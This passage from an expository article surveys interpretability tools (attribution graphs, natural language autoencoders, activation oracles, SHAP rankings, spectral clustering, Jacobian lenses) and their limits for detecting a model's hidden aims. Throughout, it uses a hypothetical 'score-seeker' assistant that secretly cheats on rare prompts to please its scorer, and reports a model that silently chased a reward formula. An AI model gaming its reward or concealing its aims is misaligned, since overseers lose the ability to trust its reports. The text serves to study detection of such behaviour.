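where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which applies the method to a model that accepts images as well as text. To take made-up numbers, suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 towards a Texas feature, so that it contributes 2. If an error node contributes 0.5 and another feature contributes −0.3, the Texas feature's total input is 2.2, and most of it comes from Dallas.

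Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along every path. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix M. Then M² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

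M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten. After that, much of the work is manual. Researchers read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features that seem to do the same job. "Texas" in the Dallas graph is one of these groups.

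The finished graph is still a hypothesis, since it describes the adapted replacement model and the original may work differently. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For example, the graph for "36+59=" had one pathway that worked out the last digit of the sum and another that estimated its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the pathways are separate, and the new digit matches the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest, so the graph predicted which digit would change but not its new value.

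Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. If a graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the same frozen weights determine both the edge and the test result. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the effects on later features and on the output also match. They often had to push features to negative values, not just switch them off, to get a clear effect, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. So a successful test is good evidence that a mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes when nobody is intervening.

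### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph covers. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt, rather than from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that runs all the way back to the prompt. In one example, the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so nearly 40% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes.

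A graph can cover much of the computation and still describe it inaccurately. To check accuracy, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but not to the exact size of each effect.

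The adapted replacement model matches the original less accurately as effects pass through more layers. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean a change in exactly the same direction). But the discrepancies compounded over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. Individual steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. This is a problem for claims about aims, which usually depend on a chain from a representation of some outcome to the choice of an answer.

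Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies they published are successes. Suppose a researcher tries to explain 100 of an assistant's answers, succeeds with 25, and finds no estimate of a scorer's reaction in those 25. The other 75 are still unexplained and may well involve more complicated computations.

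### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves between positions, but not why attention moves it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt". The graph traced the answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It did not show why the model attended to that word, presumably because it also followed "Aunt". When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the position of option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), presents a method for explaining attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to the graphs.

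Error nodes are another gap, and they can hide the whole explanation. In one case, a user asked for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before its reply, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They were not surprised, because the text was unlike most of the replacement model's training data. But strange and adversarial prompts are often the ones that matter most for safety.

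The graphs also include only active features, although a feature can matter because it has been suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. If the score-seeker cheated on a programming task because something had suppressed its tendency to report failure, an ordinary graph of its answer would not include the suppressed features. Researchers would have to guess which ones to look for, or find a similar prompt on which the model was honest.

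Finally, the labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes labelled a feature as responding to any sum ending in 5 when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No comparable list of inputs exists for a concept like "what the scorer would approve of". A feature may also be much narrower than its label. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

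### Translating activations into English

Attribution graphs take time to read, even for experts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a newer method that produces explanations in ordinary language.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes the activation at one layer and one token and writes a few short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation, V(h) the verbaliser's text and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

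‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to the best reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

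A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the text removes 70% of the error left by guessing the mean.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a piece of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. They later penalised the verbaliser for departing too far from what it had learned. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating Opus's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

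In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a number plate identifies a car without revealing how the engine works. They contrast reconstruction with the Dallas experiment, where the model's own answer could have proved the explanation wrong.

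### From a rabbit to a mouse

Interventions can test these descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the "rabbit" couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break before the second line, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that this model had planned the rhyme too.

The researchers then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both the original and the edited text to the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting activation from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction that should turn a plan for "rabbit" into a plan for "mouse". They added it to the model's real activation h at the line break:

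h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked only about half the time, though, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

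This shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme and that an edited description can change the rhyme in the intended direction. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had been planning.

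They therefore ran another experiment in which the edit did not name the new answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much as the score-seeker might. The verbaliser's text did mention it. They edited that text to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction.

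Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the edit as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers were penalised. On that reading, the activation affects the model's choice but could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

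### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For example, the verbaliser's text for the rabbit poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, notes that such mistakes are easy to catch by checking the original text, but that the same problem may affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

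Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors by checking what the descriptions claimed about the input text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim.

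These results suggest looking for themes instead of details, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important with another method. But the researchers could test these rules of thumb only on claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether they work as well for claims about what a model wants or plans. Recurrence in particular could mislead if a verbaliser tends to describe models as scheming, since it would repeat the same mistake at every token.

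Later studies give more reason for caution. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. For each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. Even so, the descriptions were informative enough that another model, seeing only the description, could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

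Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their measure can count true claims about the activation as confabulation. If a model were planning a rhyme that had not yet appeared in the text, for example, a correct description of the plan would count as unsupported, but the contradicted names are hard to defend this way.

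*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a reason why training tolerates false details. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in one released autoencoder's descriptions to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of them, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto removed the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the text. If the gist is right, false details therefore do little to worsen the verbaliser's training score.

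Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. These changes did little harm to the reconstruction, so private codes are a known risk of the method but have not been established in the Claude versions.

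Researchers have since reduced the number of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and, near the end of training, rewarded claims that another model judged to be true. This improved accuracy substantially, but rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then got worse even as reconstruction continued to improve, so a high reconstruction score is a poor guide to how useful a description is.

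### Probes and activation oracles

Two other tools start from a question the researcher chooses. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is false, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by about 10 percentage points, and that the oracles sometimes gave confident answers that were made up. Asking whether a model is hiding something can lead the oracle to produce a plausible story about concealment even when nothing in the activation supports it. An autoencoder isn't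 given a question, so a mention of concealment in its output is somewhat stronger evidence.

### Predicting what happens on a similar prompt

If an explanation identifies the real cause of an output, it should help predict what happens when that cause is removed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* They used an AI agent to search a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function that generates random numbers. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

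Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs the agent could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a list of active features. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The result held for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies.

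The reason seems to be that the tools rarely identified causes. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's text explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. The outputs sometimes helped the agent and sometimes misled it. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene on the model, since that would have been close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The result therefore does not count against attribution graphs that researchers have confirmed by intervention. In tests on models with planted behaviours, by contrast, tools of the same kinds have helped.

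Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in a test closer to the score-seeker. They showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether a description of its activation revealed if the mark had caused the error. Their improvements to the autoencoder did not make the descriptions better at revealing this. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

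That possibility matters for any argument that generalizes from one input to many, because a claim about a model's aim is largely a claim about what the model would do in other circumstances. If the activations on one prompt do not contain that information, even a perfect description of them would not provide it, and researchers would have to get it from experiments on other prompts or from the weights.

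### A checklist for one explanation

Before using one explanation as evidence for anything wider, a researcher should be able to confirm the following:

1. The model reliably gives this output. The researcher has sampled the answer many times and checked that it survives small, irrelevant changes to the prompt.
2. The explanation covers the step that matters. In an attribution graph, the path from the supposed cause to the output does not start at an error node or depend on an unexplained attention pattern. The researcher has also compared the prompt with a similar one to look for silent features.
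3. The labels have survived attempts to break them. If a feature is supposed to represent the scorer's approval, the researcher has tested it on prompts where the scorer would approve of an answer that the user would dislike.
4. An intervention on the original model changed its output in a way the researcher had predicted in advance, and a random change of the same size did not.
5. A method with different weaknesses gives the same result. Two autoencoders trained on the same summaries may share the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little.
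6. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of editing the prompt, in a case where reading the conversation alone would not have been enough.
7. The researcher has disclosed how many prompts they tried, how they chose this one and how many of the others they failed to explain.

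## Combining explanations from many inputs

Suppose a researcher has explained an assistant's answers to 10,000 prompts, and every explanation has passed the checks above. Nobody can keep 10,000 explanations in mind, so the researcher has to summarize them, for example as a ranking, a few typical cases, a set of groups or a list of rules. Each kind of summary leaves out different information, so a fact that is obvious in one can be missing from another.

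### Averages and rankings

The most common way to combine explanations is to average them. SHAP, for example, gives each input variable a score for its share of a prediction. Its software package averages the absolute values of each variable's scores over all training examples and ranks the variables by the result. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work.

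Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. If an influence scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its plain average is zero, as if it never mattered. Its average absolute value is 2, but this doesn't show that the influence works in both directions. Neither average helps much in finding rare influences, as a made-up example with the score-seeker's 10,000 prompts shows.

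| Influence on the answer | Scores on the 10,000 prompts | Mean | Mean absolute value | Range | Prompts where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the request | +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 4 | 99.99% |
| User's politeness | +0.3 on all | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Scorer's likely reaction | +5 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.01% |

The scorer's reaction ranks last by mean absolute value, although it is the only thing that distinguishes the score-seeker from the helper. It ranks first by range (the highest score minus the lowest). But this only works if the sample includes the one prompt that matters, and a small random sample probably would not. A language model also has millions of internal features, and many will have a single very high score for harmless reasons, such as an unusual surname in one prompt.

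Okeson and colleagues trained a model on data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They compared the usual average, the mean absolute value, with three alternatives: the range, the "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and how often a variable is among the three most influential. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three influences for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute value than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%.

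The typical range can help find sizeable groups of people whom a model treats differently, but it can't reveal a rare trigger because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of scores at each end. In the example above, the typical range for the scorer's reaction would be zero.

When Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers all four rankings, the developers became less certain about what the model had learned, as intended. One of them noticed that blood pressure ranked highly in a health dataset, looked more closely and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, probably because of missing or mistyped values. The developers also worried that comparing several rankings would take too long.

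### Choosing a few cases to read

A researcher can avoid averages by reading a small number of complete explanations. The difficulty is choosing them, since ten random cases may all illustrate the same thing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called SP-LIME. It first runs LIME on every example and adds up the absolute scores of each word v to get a total importance, I_v. It then looks for a set of at most B examples that maximises

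Σ_v I_v × [1 if v appears in the explanation of at least one chosen example, otherwise 0]

In practice, the method builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one whose words add the most importance not yet covered. A second example that relies on the same words as the first adds nothing, so the reader sees a variety of explanations.

Reading explanations can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They also asked people to choose the better of two classifiers, one trained on a biased dataset. According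 to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% chose correctly after seeing explanations of random examples, and more did so after seeing explanations of examples picked by SP-LIME.

SP-LIME reduces the number of explanations a person has to read, but not the number that must be computed, because it explains every example before choosing which ones to show. In 2016, explaining one prediction by a large image network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes, so explaining 1,000 images would have taken about a week.

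If the data contained only the three influences in the table, SP-LIME would pick the score-seeker's crucial prompt first, because it is the only prompt on which all three appear. But a real assistant has thousands of influences. The scorer's reaction would add 5 to the total, while other prompts could add hundreds by covering a common influence, so a researcher with time to read 30 explanations would probably never reach the crucial prompt.

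### Grouping explanations by strategy

Averages can also hide common differences. An image classifier might recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow. A heatmap, which marks how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, shows which part the classifier used in each picture. But the average of all the heatmaps only highlights the middle of the image, where ships usually are.

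*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes spectral relevance analysis, a method for finding groups of similar heatmaps. It computes a heatmap for every image in a category and shrinks the heatmaps to the same size. It then links similar heatmaps into a network and looks for parts with few links between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links help determine the number of groups, since a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at each group and works out what its members have in common.

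Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four groups among its heatmaps for horses. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the other two, it responded to a source tag, a line of text in the corner crediting the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

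The researchers had also inspected heatmaps from a second classifier, a neural network, for all 20 categories in the collection. They did not notice until they grouped the heatmaps that the network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each image square. This padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures because it continued the sky. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

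These groups reflect location, because that is what heatmaps record. The two source-tag groups seem to be a single strategy that the method split because the tag is in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs. The method could also merge two strategies that use the same part of the input for different reasons. Word scores cannot distinguish the helper's soup recipe from the score-seeker's, so grouping those scores would not separate the two either. A strategy also needs enough examples to form a group. The tag affected a fifth of the horse pictures, but a strategy that appeared in only one prompt in 10,000 would produce an outlier, which somebody would have to decide to investigate.

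### Grouping features in a language model

Researchers who build attribution graphs also group features that seem to do the same job, usually by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this step, using individual neurons as the features. For each feature on each prompt, their system measures which words in the prompt activated it and which possible next tokens it made more or less likely. If a is how similar two features are in what activates them, and c is how similar they are in their effects, then their overall similarity on that prompt is

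s = 2ac / (a + c)

with any negative value of a or c set to zero. Suppose two features respond to the same words, so that a is 0.9. If their effects are only slightly similar, with c at 0.3, then s is 0.45. If they push the model towards opposite answers, c is negative and s is zero, which helps to keep features with opposite effects apart. The system averages s over all the prompts on which both features are part of the graph and then sorts the features into groups.

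One language model then writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's measurements from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real measurements. One test used hand-made groups of Llama 3.1 8B features that help answer the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and automatic descriptions of a group's effects scored better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

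Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt in which a hurried user complains about Llama's "ridiculous" advice and mentions having five pills left over. Llama sometimes gave dangerous advice in reply, such as taking all five at once. The researchers combined graphs from 150 variations of this prompt and sorted the features into 20 groups. One group responded to the word "pills" and steered the model towards a safe reply, while another responded to "ridiculous" and had the opposite effect. The original prompt produced harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off the first group raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of the second raised it to 90%.

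Those effects are large, but switching off the first group also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Switching off a third group eliminated harmful advice, but Arora and colleagues think that group is involved in following instructions generally. The groups also cover only variations on a single prompt, so they don't explain how Llama handles medical questions in general.

ADAG's averaging has the same weakness as a ranking. If two features behave identically on 9,999 prompts and completely differently on one, their average similarity is 0.9999, so they will almost certainly end up in the same group.

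### Rules that can be scored

People often generalise from explanations without writing down exactly what they have concluded. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, the word "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48 and the word "for" a score of −0.02. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the model gives a lot of weight to very positive words and ignores minor ones.

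ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule, which specifies a set of words and a range that their scores should fall in. Three numbers then measure the rule's quality:

- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores really are in the range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the score of a randomly chosen word would be in the range.

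Sharpness is necessary because a rule that allows any score would always be valid. The rule suggested by "memorable" is that any word at least as positive should score 0.48 or more. It covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but it is valid only 3.1% of the time. To make it valid about 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to −0.01 through 1, which reduced its sharpness to 28.6%. The widened rule means little more than that very positive words seldom count against a film.

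Reading more explanations did not reliably produce highly valid rules. Zhou and colleagues derived rules for positive words and for common words such as "the" from 1, 10 or 30 reviews, chosen either at random or for variety, using the method from SP-LIME. With ten reviews, only one combination of rule and method was more than 80% valid. The varied reviews generally led to less valid rules than the random ones because they contained too few common words. A varied selection is good for discovering what a model can do, but it misrepresents the model's usual behavior.

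Zhou and colleagues used 300 reviews and about three hours' work to write nine rules that together covered every word. On reviews they had not used to write the rules, the set was valid 89.4% of the time. This was a modest improvement on chance, because the ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen score would have fallen within them about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as "only a crude understanding". Writing the rules also corrected the natural assumption that the model ignores common words. More than a third of these words had scores outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, apparently because SHAP removes words to measure their effect and the model judges ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

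An explicit rule has the advantage that anyone can check it and list its exceptions. For the score-seeker, the rule "the scorer's likely reaction has no influence on the answer" would cover all 10,000 prompts and be valid on 99.99% of them, but the one exception is the case the researcher needed to find. The exceptions to a safety claim therefore deserve more attention than its validity score.

### Averaging before explaining

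Researchers can also average a model's activations first and then explain the average. A sparse autoencoder, one of the main tools for finding features, is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. It normally does this for every token, so if 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 feature activations to look through.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They reported the work in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The most active features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active feature from the averaged version was about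 wrong answers to number puzzles.

Another model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Der and colleagues explain that the ordinary features often capture specific words or phrases. The averaged features are more likely to describe what a reply is about, but they may miss signs of a hidden aim that appear only briefly. For example, a feature direction present with a strength of 5 on one token out of 500 contributes 0.01 to the average.

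### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages the effect of changing an activation on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a way to read which words a model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never outputs them.

Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to it has some effect on the activations in the final layer, at that token and at later tokens t′. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes this effect. The J-lens uses its average,

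J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. The result is one fixed table of numbers for each layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual last step to get a probability for every token. The highest-ranked tokens form a short list of words.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts is meant to remove the prompt-specific part and leave only the general tendency. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

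The lens averages the table, not the activations, so rare events are not automatically diluted. A researcher can apply the table to any prompt, including the one in 10,000 on which the score-seeker cheats, and read the activations there. In a model trained to appease the biases of the programs that scored it, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". This works only if the researcher examines the relevant prompt and the average table is roughly right for it. Derivatives can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when averaged, just like the scores of +2 and −2. If increasing an activation makes the word "cheat" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. A connection that exists only when a trigger is present would also barely affect the table.

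The average also has a practical problem. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens produced mostly meaningless lists. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* showed that the tool largely caused this, rather than a lack of concepts in those layers that the model could put into words. The R-lens treats some parts of the network as constants when calculating backwards from the final layer, because its developers suspected that errors accumulate along the way. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first found it at layer 14. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

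A further version, the J++ lens, changed how the averaging works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens gives every token position equal weight, so a few positions with very noisy derivatives can distort the average. If the derivative is 0.1 at 99 positions and −50 at one noisy position, the average is about −0.4, which has the wrong sign for nearly every position. Averaging can therefore nearly erase a rare influence of moderate size while letting a rare but very large error dominate the result.

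The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor word lists. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also adopted the earlier fix for accumulating errors and filtered out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. The end result is still a single table for each layer, whereas spectral relevance analysis keeps the clusters as separate findings. If a model did something unusual at positions that also gave unreadable lists, this procedure would discard those positions along with the noise.

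### When explanations fit new inputs

A mathematical result gives conditions under which explanations that fit a sample will also fit inputs outside it. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, consider a model f and a sample S of m inputs drawn at random from a distribution D. At each point x′ there is a simple explanation g_x′, such as a linear formula, that approximates f nearby. They measure the quality of the explanations by the average of

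( f(x) − g_x′(x) )²

where x is an input from D and x′ is a random point in its neighbourhood. In other words, they take an explanation made for one input and check how well it predicts the model's output on a neighbouring one. Their theorem is that, with high probability,

error on new inputs from D ≤ error on the sample + O( ρ × R × ln m )

R measures how flexible the simple explanations are and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other factor, ρ, measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √m if they are completely separate.

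For a sample of 10,000 inputs, √m is 100. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the extra term is about 0.01 if the neighbourhoods coincide and 1 if they are separate. If they are separate, adding more inputs does not shrink the term. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a summary for a wider audience, Nagarajan and Li (2021) explain that an explanation for a tiny neighbourhood rests on only the few sampled points inside it, so it may not fit other points. Wide neighbourhoods avoid this, but explanations can approximate only fairly simple models well across them. On several small datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood sizes that kept the explanations accurate while ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2, which is about 6 for 10,000 inputs.

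A companion theorem bounds a model's error on new data by the sum of its error on the training data, the error of the explanations and a similar term for overlap. A model that simple explanations describe well over wide neighbourhoods should therefore also perform well on new data from the same source.

Both theorems apply only to the distribution D that the sample came from. If a researcher samples ordinary conversations, the theorems offer no guarantee about prompts written by an attacker or about a new kind of task. They also concern average error, which rare mistakes barely change. Explanations that treated the score-seeker as a helper would be wrong on one prompt in 10,000. If each mistake counted as an error of 1, the average error would be 0.0001. Li and colleagues also point out that for high-dimensional data, such as images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap and the bound becomes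 trivial. Prompts to a language model are likely to have the same problem, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what generalisation requires than for certifying an assistant.

### What an aggregate describes

An aggregate describes the model on the sampled inputs, as measured by the chosen statistic. Changing the sample can reverse the result even if the model and statistic stay the same. Suppose the researcher replaces half of the 10,000 prompts with programming tasks on which an honest answer would score badly, and the scorer's reaction has a strength of 5 on each. The reaction's mean absolute value rises from 0.0005 to about 2.5, moving it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

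Both rankings are correct, but the first describes ordinary use, in which the scorer's reaction hardly ever matters, and the second describes prompts chosen to make it matter. Readers can't tell which a ranking describes if it is published without its sampling method. The sample also excludes prompts that the researcher tried and failed to explain, which were about three quarters of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues studied.

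The second sample would expose the score-seeker, but the researcher must already suspect that scoring is what matters to build that sample. Without that suspicion, adding ordinary prompts will mostly produce more of the same explanations. The mechanism itself and the conditions under which the weights would activate it may be a better source of clues.

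## Tracing a mechanism from one input into the model's weights

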